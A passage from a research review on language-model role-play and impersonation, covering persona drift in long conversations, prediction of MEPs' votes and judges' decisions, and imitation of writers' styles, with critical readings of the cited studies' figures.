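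Apart from moral character, reasoning is the only one of these explanations that the researchers tested by changing it alone. It accounts for some of the disagreement. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B had English gaps of only 0.04 and 3.47 points on FURINA, not so far from what Jun and colleagues found with the same models. But reasoning doesn't always favour known characters. The two GPT-oss models in the first version of their study also reason before they reply, and both scored significantly higher on CoSER with invented characters. The smaller one scored 23.5 with invented characters and 14.0 with known ones.

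The better-controlled experiments, by Peng and Chen and by Jun and colleagues, suggest that a known name adds little once the prompt fully describes the character. FURINA's larger gaps may be due more to the particular characters it uses than to their fame, at least for non-reasoning models.

Such a description is hard to get for an MEP. A fan wiki contains enough about a television character to fill in their goals, moral standards and behaviour in close relationships. A party website gives a new MEP's career and committee posts, but to fill in the other fields, a user would have to know the MEP personally or guess. The model would follow a wrong guess as faithfully as a right one.

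## Staying in character over a long conversation

Most of the experiments so far scored single replies or short scenes. But a user might ask a model to play the MEP and answer fifty letters from voters in one conversation. For each reply, the software sends the model the whole conversation up to that point, with the profile at the top. If the profile is 700 words long and each letter and its reply add 300, the profile's share of that text falls from 70% after the first reply to under 5% after the fiftieth.

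When a model chooses the next token, it gives every earlier token a share of its attention. The shares add up to 1, so new messages can leave less attention for the character's profile. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li's team suggested that the instructions had received less attention as the conversation grew.

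If a profile loses influence, prominence could have two opposite effects. A model playing the head of state can fall back on what it learned in training, but it learned little about the MEP, which should widen the gap between them. However, the conversation also fills up with the character's own replies, which record their opinions and show how they talk. These replies should help more with the MEP and so narrow the gap.

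### Known and invented characters over 24 turns

Jun and colleagues tested this in the first version of their study by having three models play known and invented characters in CoSER scenes of 6, 12, 18 and 24 turns. In a scene with three characters, 24 turns gave each about eight lines. The table shows how many points higher the known characters scored, with negative numbers where the invented ones scored higher.

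| Model | 6 turns | 12 turns | 18 turns | 24 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 2.33 | −1.51 | −2.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.55 | 1.77 | 3.93 | −0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.06 | 5.31 | −0.19 | −2.92 |

All three models scored higher with the known characters at 6 turns and lower with them at 24. Jun and colleagues call this a consistent decline, which overstates the result. Each model's gap grew at some point in between, and only one of the 12 differences, DeepSeek's at 12 turns, is statistically significant. Scores can also change when the test is repeated. At the default length of 18 turns, DeepSeek scored 51.20 with known characters in the study's main comparison but 49.92 in this one.

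The averages also hide large differences. At 24 turns, Qwen3-8B scored 9.48 points higher on how human the characters seemed when it played invented characters, but 6.38 points higher on story quality when it played known ones. Between 6 and 24 turns, all three models' scores for fidelity to the character fell for known characters relative to invented ones, although Qwen3-8B's score for known characters was already 3.18 points lower at 6 turns.

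Jun and colleagues attribute the change to known characters getting worse while invented ones held steady or improved. Known characters' scores fell by 3 to 7 points with every model, but invented characters' scores rose with DeepSeek, barely changed with Qwen3-8B and fell with Qwen3-235B. CoSER adjusts scores for longer scenes, and if that adjustment is wrong, the scores may not really have fallen. The gap between the two groups avoids this problem, provided their scenes were equally long.

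The judge could also have caused some of the change. If it finds more flaws in characters it already knows, each extra turn gives it another chance to find one.

### Where the model's attention went

To explain the shrinking gap, Jun and colleagues measured attention inside Qwen3-8B. They divided the text in front of the model into the profile, the history of the conversation and the text the model was generating itself. For each part $s$, they calculated

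$$\text{lift}_s = \frac{A_s}{|s|/T}$$

where $A_s$ is the part's share of attention, $|s|$ its length in tokens and $T$ the length of the whole text. They took $A_s$ from the model's last layer, at the last token of the reply. A lift of 1 means that a part received exactly as much attention as its length would predict, and a lift of 2 means twice as much.

They also calculated a saturation layer for each part, which is the layer by which the part has received 95% of the attention it gets across the model's layers. A higher number means the model uses that part later.

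| Quantity | Known, 6 turns | Known, 24 turns | Invented, 6 turns | Invented, 24 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift of the profile | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Lift of the history | 3.57 | 1.78 | 2.87 | 1.43 |
| Lift of the model's own text | 65.06 | 72.46 | 56.36 | 63.76 |
| Saturation layer of the profile | 6.55 | 8.34 | 5.95 | 7.28 |

Jun and colleagues conclude that in longer scenes the model relies less on the conversation and more on its own output and its training. Since the lift of its own text is higher with known characters at every length, they argue that remembering a famous character eventually makes it harder to stay in character.

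The figures don't support much of this. The lift of the model's own text rose by 7.40 for both groups, so the difference between them was 8.70 at both 6 and 24 turns. That unchanged difference can't by itself explain why the gap in scores closed. The lift of the history halved for both groups. The lift of the profile rose, slightly more for known characters, but it should have fallen if the model was relying less on its profile.

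Only the saturation layer fits their account. It rose by 1.79 layers for known characters and 1.33 for invented ones, so the model used the known characters' profiles at increasingly late layers. Nobody has shown that a difference of about half a layer makes a reply worse.

Comparing lift between short and long conversations is also misleading, because lift depends on the total amount of text, $T$. If a reply keeps the same length and the same share of attention, its lift rises in proportion to $T$. An 11% increase in $T$ for known characters and a 13% increase for invented ones would produce the entire rise of 7.40, and 18 more turns of dialogue probably add more than that. The history may even have gained attention while its lift halved. For example, if the history grew from 5% to 15% of the text, a known character's history would have received about 18% of the attention at 6 turns and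 27% at 24.

A model's attention to its own earlier replies doesn't show that it is drawing on its training, because those replies are in its context along with the rest of the conversation. A more direct test would be to count how often its replies contain true facts about the character that the prompt didn't supply.

In revising their paper, Jun and colleagues moved the attention figures to an appendix, unchanged, and kept the conclusion that a known identity becomes harmful in long scenes. The figures presumably come from the original profiles, since the rest of the revision uses shorter ones. But they no longer present the fading advantage of fame as their main finding, and now conclude that familiarity has a negligible effect in both single replies and longer scenes, so famous characters have little advantage to lose as a scene goes on.

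### Drift towards the model's default

Other studies of long conversations have tested whether characters stay distinct from one another and from the model's usual manner. An early one, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), had models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela and Marilyn Monroe. The prompts contained little more than a name, so the models had to recall almost everything else. After a short chat on an unrelated topic, such as chess or a joke, each character filled in a questionnaire about ten values, including tradition and power.

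The researchers then checked whether the characters stayed in the same order, ranked by how strongly they held a value, when the topic of the chat changed. If Gandalf valued tradition more than Gollum did after a chat about chess, he should still do so after a joke. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed. Mixtral, the most stable model, reached 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the real people. Studies of human volunteers had found higher correlations, 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, so the characters' order changed more from one topic to another than the volunteers' order did over several years.

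Mixtral's correlation for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43. But each character's ranking of the ten values stayed fairly stable across topics. Kovač and colleagues concluded that the characters were drifting towards a similar set of values.

This study provides little evidence about prominence. The researchers first picked Tolkien characters by the length of their Wikipedia pages, then swapped some to include more women and villains. They calculated the correlation for each group as a whole, so we can't tell whether Gandalf was steadier than Lungorthin, an obscure Balrog on the same list. The real people had more stable values than the Tolkien characters, especially with Qwen-72B (0.46 against 0.24). This may not be due to fame, because the prompts for the real people also included dates and occupations, and the two groups differ in many other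 ways.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and HAL 9000, in conversations of over 100 rounds. A round is one user message and one reply. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers asked the model the same test questions at ten points in each conversation, from start to end.

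As conversations went on, the models reproduced the characters' knowledge and style less well and broke character more often. The decline was steeper when the user wanted help with tasks. The models' personality scores moved away from the characters' and towards the scores the same models got without a role. Larger models also drifted, but less. After 102 rounds of being interviewed as the vampire Lestat, a Gemma model answered a question about crack cocaine by saying it was programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant.

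Answering fifty letters is a task of this kind, so the MEP's later replies may well sound more like the model's ordinary letters. The head of state's replies may too, since all eight characters in the experiment were well known and their fame did not prevent the drift. Fame might still slow the drift, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues had no obscure characters for comparison.

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested only unfamiliar characters. The researchers took 118 from 40 stories, half published in 2026 and half unpublished, after checking that the models could neither continue the text nor identify the characters with their names hidden. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then played out the rest of each story, typically over 18 rounds. The researchers interviewed the characters at five points about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores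 were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median change over a story was zero for every model.

When GPT-5.5 had only a character's name, location and factual memories, it at first inferred much of the personality from the story, then moved away from that personality. A full profile was therefore enough to keep most characters consistent without help from training data, but between 17% and 34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the researchers' test of whether the persona was still present.

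These results don't necessarily conflict with the drift that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found. The stories were much shorter than 100 rounds, they focused on the characters, and the models were newer.

Models can also drift away from their usual assistant manner. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models with no assigned role stayed close to that manner when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed their emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness. Impersonation can even improve as a conversation goes on. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated speakers in civic deliberation, fine-tuned models' later turns were often easier to match to the right speaker than their earlier ones.

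Few studies directly compare how impersonations of well-known and little-known figures drift. Jun and colleagues' turn experiment does, but it stops at 24 turns and covers only fictional characters. An experiment on real politicians could give the model equally long profiles of prominent and obscure ones, run each conversation for 100 rounds, and check the replies against material the model hadn't seen.

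### Consistent but false

Most measures of drift compare a character with its own earlier replies or with its profile, so they can miss errors that were there from the start. For example, if the profile doesn't mention the MEP's education, the model might say in its first reply that she studied law in Turku, when she actually studied engineering in Oulu. The invented degree is now part of the conversation, and the model can repeat it consistently in every later reply.

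Asking the question again in ten new conversations would give a better idea of whether the model learned the answer in training. If the answers name five different universities, they are guesses. Even if every answer is Turku, the model may have learned something false, perhaps about a namesake, and only an outside source can rule that out.

A character can also describe itself consistently without acting accordingly. In *Stable Personas* (2026), characters' questionnaire answers about themselves barely changed over 18 turns, but other models' ratings of how much the assigned persona showed in the conversation kept falling. The ratings may have fallen because the topic changed and gave the raters less evidence of the persona, so they don't prove that the characters acted less like it.

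Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for her traits each time. But when the story reached a point where her profile called for force, the model had her back down, as it also did without her profile. Across all the characters, interview scores were almost unrelated to how often the profile changed what a character did. A model playing an MEP would pass the same interviews by telling every voter that she is a rebel, even if it always had her vote with her party.

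A user could avoid drift across the fifty letters by starting a new conversation for each one, using the same profile. But the model would then have no record of the details it had already made up, so the MEP might have studied law in one letter and medicine in the next.

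## Imitating real people: their manner, opinions and decisions

An MEP may call herself a rebel but always vote with her party, and the Parliament's voting records would show this. Kreutner and colleagues used these records to check imitations of 710 MEPs against 27,770 real votes on 47 proposals in 2024. Before voting as a member, the model was given what each political group's representative had said about the proposal, with the speakers' names and groups removed.

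### How much the name predicts

About 77% of the real votes were in favour, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. Weighted F1, the study's measure of accuracy, combines a score for each of these choices. For a choice $c$, the precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's predictions of $c$ that were right, and the recall $R_c$ is the share of the real $c$ votes that it predicted. Then

$$F_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}, \qquad \text{weighted F1} = \sum_c s_cF_c$$

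where $s_c$ is the share of real votes that were $c$. A model that always votes in favour has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on that choice, so its $F_c$ there is 0.87. It scores 0 on the other two choices. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67, which is where the study's baseline of 0.666 comes from.

Given only the member's name, the small Llama model closed less than 5% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Adding the national party raised this to 17%, and also adding the member's age, gender, birthplace, country and European group raised it to 19%.

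A larger model might benefit more from the name, since larger models recall more obscure facts. Kreutner and colleagues tested names alone only with the 8-billion-weight Llama model. They got their best score, 0.793, by giving a 70-billion-weight model the full description.

The small model seems to have known little about most members. It had an average of about 39 chances per member, one for each vote, to mention the right European group, but only 0.73% of its written reasoning did so. Adding the description improved the predictions even for the 150 members whose group the model named at least once, so the description still helped when the model knew something about the politician.

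A direct test of the effect of prominence would compare name-only predictions for well-known and obscure members. Kreutner and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison, and it is hard to find elsewhere. The comparison would also need careful controls. A group's leaders help set its line and so usually vote with it, which makes them easy to predict whether or not the model has learned anything about them. Other members become well known because they vote against their group.

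### A type of politician

Even the best model seems to have simulated a type of politician more than an individual. The table compares the model's weighted F1 with that of two methods that ignore the individual. One always predicts a vote in favour. The other uses a text classifier to decide whether a group's representative spoke positively about the proposal, then predicts the same vote for every member of that group.

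| Political group | Always in favour | Group's speech | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.793 |
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.711 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| Greens | 0.768 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.592 |
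| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.529 |

The speech method can't distinguish between members of the same group, yet it achieved three quarters of the best model's improvement over a baseline of always voting in favour. It did have the advantage of using information about which group each speech came from.

For liberals and socialists, the best model did little or no better than always voting in favour. When Kreutner and colleagues gave the same model no role, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals, and its votes matched those two groups most closely. A high score for a liberal MEP may therefore mean only that she votes as the model does by default. The description made the most difference for members on the right, whose votes are furthest from that default, but their scores were still the lowest.

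The best model predicted a group's majority position correctly in 86% of cases. In the centre-left and liberal groups, most of the remaining errors involved members who had voted against their group. Sometimes the model got a whole group's position wrong. For example, it predicted that the European People's Party would support the bill on driving licences, but most of the party opposed it.

The simulated members did not all follow their parties. The median variance of votes within a national party was 0.11, close to the real figure of 0.13, but this doesn't show that the right members dissented. About 13% of the models' predictions also changed between repeated runs, so some of the disagreement between party colleagues may have been due to chance.

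If an MEP votes with her party on 37 out of 39 proposals, a model that always follows the party line will get 95% of her votes right and miss only the two that set her apart from her colleagues. An overall score therefore can't show whether a model has learned anything about her as an individual. To find out, researchers would have to separately score the votes on which members broke with their party.

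Kreutner and colleagues' test with reversed speeches also suggests that the imitations were shallow. They had a model rewrite each speech to argue the opposite, then repeated the simulated votes. Simulated members of the far-left and right-wing groups changed their votes much more often than simulated centrists did. A model that imitates a member's positions faithfully should be harder to sway with other people's arguments. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rewritten speeches may also have differed in length and style.

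### Predicting decisions from a person's record

*Political Actor Agent* (2024) built a profile of each US legislator from 20 of their past votes, and its version based on GPT-4o-mini predicted later votes better than earlier methods had. Past decisions give a model more information about a politician than a party label does, but in a two-party system, 20 votes may mostly reveal the party.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could predict the decisions of US Supreme Court justices without being told their names. A model first read a justice's past opinions and rated each one on 14 dimensions, such as whether it leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. The researchers averaged these ratings into a profile. They then gave ten models the profile, the facts of a new case and a yes-or-no legal question, and asked how the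 justice would answer.

The test contained 110 cases, each with one justice who wrote for the majority and one who wrote the dissent. The two always gave opposite answers, so a model with no profile would be right exactly half the time. With the profile, models averaged 61.7% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%.

Without a profile, the models sided with the majority 91% of the time. They may have remembered some of the outcomes, since the Court had already decided these cases. Adding a profile raised their accuracy on dissenting justices from 9% to 41% and lowered it on majority justices from 91% to 83%. As with the MEPs, describing the person made the models less likely to give a default answer, but they were still usually wrong when the person disagreed with that answer.

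A profile of 14 ratings still describes a type of justice, though a much narrower one than a party does, because two justices with the same ratings would get the same predictions. Supreme Court justices are prominent enough for a model to have learned a lot about them, but Zheng and colleagues withheld the names to keep models from using this knowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the names would have added.

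### Prominent people with similar opinions

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) had GPT-4o-mini imitate 17 members of the committee that sets US interest rates, using a biography of each member. They asked every imitation the same 30 questions about monetary policy and trained a classifier to identify which imitation gave each answer. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time.

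With only a biography, the classifier was right 13% of the time, and for five members it did worse than chance. Adding the three statements from the member's record most relevant to each question raised accuracy to 48% overall and to at least 30% for every member. Although these are senior officials whose views investors follow closely, a biography was not enough to give them distinguishable opinions.

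More text about a member did not make the imitation more distinctive. The researchers split each member's record into short passages. Jeffrey Schmid had the fewest passages, 83, but the classifier recognised his imitation 93% of the time, more often than any other member's. Jerome Powell's imitation was among the hardest to recognise. Helm and Dassori suggest that the chair and the governors have the longest records but usually take similar positions. If so, an imitation of one of them may be faithful even if it sounds like the others.

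This test may also exaggerate how much of a person the imitation captured. Models often copy details from the prompt, as Occhipinti and colleagues found with biographies, and a classifier could recognise a member from a paraphrase of the retrieved statements. Helm and Dassori used the imitations' answers to rank the members from those who favour higher interest rates to those who favour lower ones, and the ranking agreed well with the members' reputations in the news. But a ranking based on a simple average of each member's past statements, represented as numbers, agreed equally well.

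The researchers also had the imitations complete real statements from their opening words and tested whether a classifier could distinguish the results from the originals. On a scale where 0 means indistinguishable and 1 means always distinguishable, the imitations scored about 0.5 with a biography alone and 0.23 with three retrieved statements. Two samples of a member's real statements, compared with each other, scored 0.15. Helm and Chen's *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) similarly found that models with access to legislators' own tweets could write new ones largely indistinguishable from the real ones. But a tweet can pass that test and still take a position the legislator rejects.

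### Why sounding authentic is not enough

Participants in a study by Herbold and colleagues found ChatGPT's *Question Time* answers more authentic than the speakers' real ones. The prompt contained only the question, the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article and an instruction to answer in a conversational tone in about 200 words.

That paragraph typically gives a politician's party and offices. Most viewers know little more than that, so an answer that fits the paragraph will probably also fit what they know about the speaker. In one part of the study, participants saw the same paragraph ChatGPT had used. They could judge whether an answer suited someone of that description, but not whether the actual politician would have given it. A real politician who unexpectedly agreed with the other side could easily seem less authentic than an imitation that followed the party line.

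Participants also rated the imitations more coherent and more relevant than the real answers, by over 1.2 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time. The real answers were transcripts of people thinking aloud on live television, and the imitations' tidiness may have raised their authenticity ratings.

Participants' familiarity with the speakers made no visible difference to their ratings. But the researchers excluded seven speakers who had no Wikipedia page, so the study can't show how convincing an imitation of a very obscure person would be.

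About half of the imitations differed from the real answers in content, but they weren't necessarily wrong. A panellist who answered the same question on two evenings might make different points each time, and the study didn't measure how similar two such answers would be. Measuring fidelity would require comparing the positions in an imitation with the speaker's record. Kreutner and colleagues could do this with votes. They noticed that some of the models' reasoning used real details of a politician's life and argued plausibly for a position the politician had voted against, and a reader without the voting record would have had no reason to doubt it.

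### The style of famous and ordinary writers

Even for famous writers, prompting a model may not produce an imitation that satisfies experts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares trained writers with three AI models at imitating 50 award-winning authors, from Nobel laureates to emerging novelists. In a similar experiment described in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI imitations after the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed habits, such as frequent clichés, that had made the AI texts recognizable.

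How well a model seems to imitate someone also depends on the measure. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), Mistral and Gemini did best at imitating the novelist Céline on a test based on sequences of three to five units of text, but GPT did better than either on a broader measure of his style.

Ordinary writers are a harder test, since a model may have seen little of their writing or none. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, studied 400 of them, including journalists, office workers, bloggers and forum users. Six models received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. The researchers then checked whether a classifier placed the right person among its top five candidates. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

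| Kind of writing | Candidates | Imitation without samples | Imitation with five samples | Person's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 100 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

Gemini scored almost as well on news without seeing any of the journalists' writing, so its high scores there don't show that it copied their styles. Journalists tend to cover particular topics, and the classifier could recognise the topic from the summary's content. For the other three kinds of writing, the samples clearly helped, but the imitations remained much harder to attribute than the real texts.

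Another classifier judged whether two texts had the same author. It matched 17% to 21% of the imitated blog posts with the originals, depending on the model, although it was about 91% accurate on real blog posts. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations harder to attribute, possibly because a narrower selection shows less of how a person writes.

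Later models did not do much better on a stricter test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three Amazon reviews by the same person and asked for a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. They counted an imitation as successful if its stylistic distance from the person's own writing was below the threshold that best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

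| Model | Successful imitations | Average distance from the person's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 0.300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 0.377 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 0.490 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0.435 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0.449 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0.484 |

For comparison, two real reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. Five of the six models therefore wrote imitations that were, on average, further from the target's style than another person's review.

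Gemini's apparent success came largely from copying. Its imitations contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the reviews it had been given, while the reviewers' own texts contained only 58 such matches with one another. In the sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", it just replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". A prompt that forbade copying only reduced the exact matches to 690. A model that copies like this, writing as the MEP, might reuse whole sentences from her letter about buses in her letter about trains. The result could look very authentic without showing that the model could write a new sentence in her style.

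Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles from a pool of 2,144, so most people would probably be harder to imitate. Among those 100, the models did better with the more consistent writers, though the relationship was not statistically significant for DeepSeek. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. The researchers also excluded Perplexity, another AI service, because it repeatedly refused the task, so their results cover only models that did the task. In Herbold and colleagues' study, ChatGPT answered every question.

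The studies tested imitations of famous and ordinary people differently, so fame may not explain why models appeared to imitate famous people better. Herbold and colleagues relied on members of the public, who overlooked large differences in style, while Wang and colleagues and Gupta and Ishihara used software built to detect such differences. The *Question Time* imitations might have failed such a test too, since an automated detector distinguished them from the real answers with 89% accuracy. A fair comparison would have models imitate famous and ordinary people on the same task and score both sets of imitations with the same test.

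### Recognising a style and reproducing it

Models recognise the writing of famous authors more easily. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) showed Llama-3-8B passages of 20 to 50 words from novels by 27 authors and asked who had written them. The model identified the author correctly 33% of the time overall, 88% for Charles Dickens and 1.3% for Marie Corelli. Its accuracy for an author correlated at 0.65 with the length of that author's Wikipedia article.

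Hicke and Mimno attribute the link between the length of an author's Wikipedia page and a model's accuracy in identifying that author mainly to memorised text. A model trained on many copies of *Great Expectations* can name its author without learning anything about how Dickens builds a sentence. When Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned Llama on passages labelled with their authors, the link disappeared. Accuracy rose to 62% for Corelli and fell to 44% for Dickens.

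The results for another model, Flan-T5 XL, show that a model can also learn to recognise style without such memories. Before fine-tuning, it named the right author for only one passage. After fine-tuning, it named the right author about 6.5 times as often as chance on novels that were not in the fine-tuning data. A model can therefore learn to recognise even an obscure author if it gets enough labelled examples.

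Models can sometimes recognise well-known bloggers too. A researcher who writes under the name janus reported that an early version of GPT-4 identified the blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. This is only one case, and the model may have relied on the comment's subject as well as its style.

Recognition is weaker evidence about imitation than it may seem. If a model has to name the author $a$ of a text $x$, the probability it should assign is

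$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_b P(x\mid b)\,P(b)}$$

where the sum covers every possible author $b$. The model can get the right answer as long as $P(x\mid a)P(a)$ is larger than the same product for anyone else. To write like the author, it has to produce a new text from $P(x\mid a)$ itself, which requires getting all of the author's habits roughly right.

Suppose Dickens used a certain construction in 10% of his sentences and other novelists used it in 1%. If a model estimated these rates at 4% and 0.5%, the construction would be almost as useful for recognising Dickens as it would be with the true rates, because the model would still treat it as eight times as common in his work. But the construction would appear in the model's imitations less than half as often as in his own writing.

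Fame can also help through the formula's $P(a)$ term, which is how likely the author is before the model has read the passage. A model that often guesses Dickens will be right about many passages by Dickens, even if it knows little about his style.

A model's own habits also make imitation harder, though they don't matter for recognition. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to identify whether a review was written by a human or by a particular one of the six models. It was about 87% accurate, even though all the models' reviews were imitations of other writers.

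### When the model knows only a name

A head of state's name alone may be enough for a model to produce an imitation that most people find convincing. The model can associate the name with well-known positions, a reputation and many examples of the person speaking. None of these studies tested this directly. Herbold and colleagues supplied a Wikipedia paragraph, and Kreutner and colleagues used names alone for a whole parliament, most of whose members are not famous.

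A private person's name gives a model almost no specific information about them. It may suggest a nationality or gender, and the model can fill in the rest with whatever is typical of such people. If the person shares a name with someone famous, the result may be less accurate than a guess. Anything particular about their opinions, choices or manner has to come from supplied material, such as their letters or a record of past decisions.

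The MEP falls between the two. Knowing her party lets a model predict most of her votes, but is little help in predicting how she would write to a voter about late trains. Errors in an imitation of her would also be harder to catch than errors in an imitation of a head of state. Thousands of people would notice if the imitated head of state took the wrong side on a famous issue, but perhaps only the MEP's staff and a few colleagues would notice if her imitation did the same on driving licences.

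## Making up for what the model does not know

A user who wants a better imitation of the MEP has to supply what the training text lacks. They can add material to the prompt, such as a fuller description or an interview transcript, or fine-tune the model. Researchers have tried both, and the results depend heavily on whether the extra material contains anything new about the person.

### An account of how the character changes

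Most profiles describe a character at a single moment, but characters change. Harry Potter wants wrongdoers punished early in his story and later learns to forgive them. *ArcANE* tests whether models can follow such changes. The researchers had language models read novels chapter by chapter and write "arcs" that each divide one aspect of a character's development into phases. They then asked the same question at every phase. For example, if a former bully comes back after ten years to ask for help, Harry should refuse early in the story, hesitate in the middle and agree near the end. A model judge compared each reply with a reference answer for that phase and scored it from 1 to 100.

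All six models did best when the prompt contained the arc up to the current chapter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 52.4 with only the character's name and the chapter, 56.7 with passages retrieved from the novel, and 62.4 with the arc. The arc beat the best alternative by only 0.5 points on scenes taken from the book, because retrieval could find the scene itself, but by 7.7 points in situations far outside the story's world. Most letters to an MEP are like those situations, since no past speech will contain the answer.

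The researchers also tested two less popular novels, Anthony Trollope's *He Knew He Was Right* and George Gissing's *The Odd Women*. The table compares them with five well-known books, including *Harry Potter* and *Anna Karenina*, for the four models that the researchers had not fine-tuned themselves.

| Model | Name and chapter only, well-known books | Name and chapter only, less popular novels | With arc, well-known books | With arc, less popular novels |
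|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 49.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 39.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |

Without the arc, every model scored 1.3 to 4.2 points lower on the less popular novels than on the popular ones. With it, three of the four scored slightly higher on the less popular ones. A good description seems to have made up for most of the gaps in the models' knowledge of these characters.

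This is encouraging, but the two groups of books had different questions, which may not have been equally hard. Both less popular novels are also free on Project Gutenberg, so the models have probably trained on the full text, if not on much discussion of it. In addition, the same automated process wrote both the arcs and the reference answers, so an arc gives the model a strong hint about which answers will score well. Human readers checked the arcs for the well-known books and approved 205 of 223, but nobody checked the arcs for the two less popular novels.

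Within the well-known books, the arc helped the 19 supporting characters more than the 6 central ones in all six models. Compared with the name and chapter alone, it raised the supporting characters' scores by 6.3 to 15.1 points, depending on the model, and the central characters' by 4.1 to 13.1. The difference within each model was 0.3 to 2.2 points. This would be expected if the arc fills gaps in a model's knowledge. But there were only six central characters, and two of the six models are fine-tuned versions of two of the others. Supporting characters also aren't necessarily obscure, since they include Severus Snape, who is more famous than the heroes of most novels.

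Such a description can be short. The researchers cut the arcs from about 10,000 characters of text to about 300, leaving only labels for each aspect and the current phase, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B stayed within 2.6 points of their scores with the full arc. Giving Qwen3-32B the arc of a different character from the same novel didn't help at all, so the benefit came from the arc's content rather than its format. I suspect that short labels work less well for people a model knows nothing about, because it can't fill in the rest from memory, but the researchers tried the labels only on the well-known books.

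### Personality types

A personality type is an even shorter description. After removing characters' names from the prompt, Peng and Chen added a four-letter Myers-Briggs type, such as INTJ, and an explanation of what the letters mean. They obtained the types in three ways. First, the model answered a 60-item questionnaire in character. Second, it answered open questions in character, and another model inferred the type. Third, they took types from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on characters' types.

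The table shows average CharacterEval scores for fidelity to the character, from 1 to 5, for the 43 characters with votes on the website.

| Source of the personality type | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.801 | 3.254 | 2.898 |
| Questionnaire | 2.975 | 3.282 | 2.887 |
| Interview | 2.960 | 3.262 | 2.884 |
| Human votes | 2.875 | 3.289 | 2.887 |

Types that the models generated worked about as well as human votes, and better for GPT-4o. However, only GPT-4o's gains were statistically significant, and Llama's scores fell slightly. Peng and Chen call the improvement consistent, but that description fits their results for some other qualities, such as how varied the replies were, better than it fits these.

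Surprisingly, a self-generated type helps even though the model inferred it from the profile already in the prompt, so it adds no new information about the character. Human votes do add information, since the voters had read the books or watched the shows, but they helped GPT-4o least. This is further evidence that the type mainly encourages a model to be expressive. Two psychology graduate students who compared replies for five *Harry Potter* characters also preferred those written with a type, but they agreed with each other only moderately often.

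If the model generated the MEP's type itself, the result would be a guess based on her party biography. It might make the letters written in her name livelier without making them more like her own.

### Fine-tuning on lesser-known characters

Fine-tuning could help by teaching a model about a particular person, or by making it better at using descriptions of people who do not appear in its training data.

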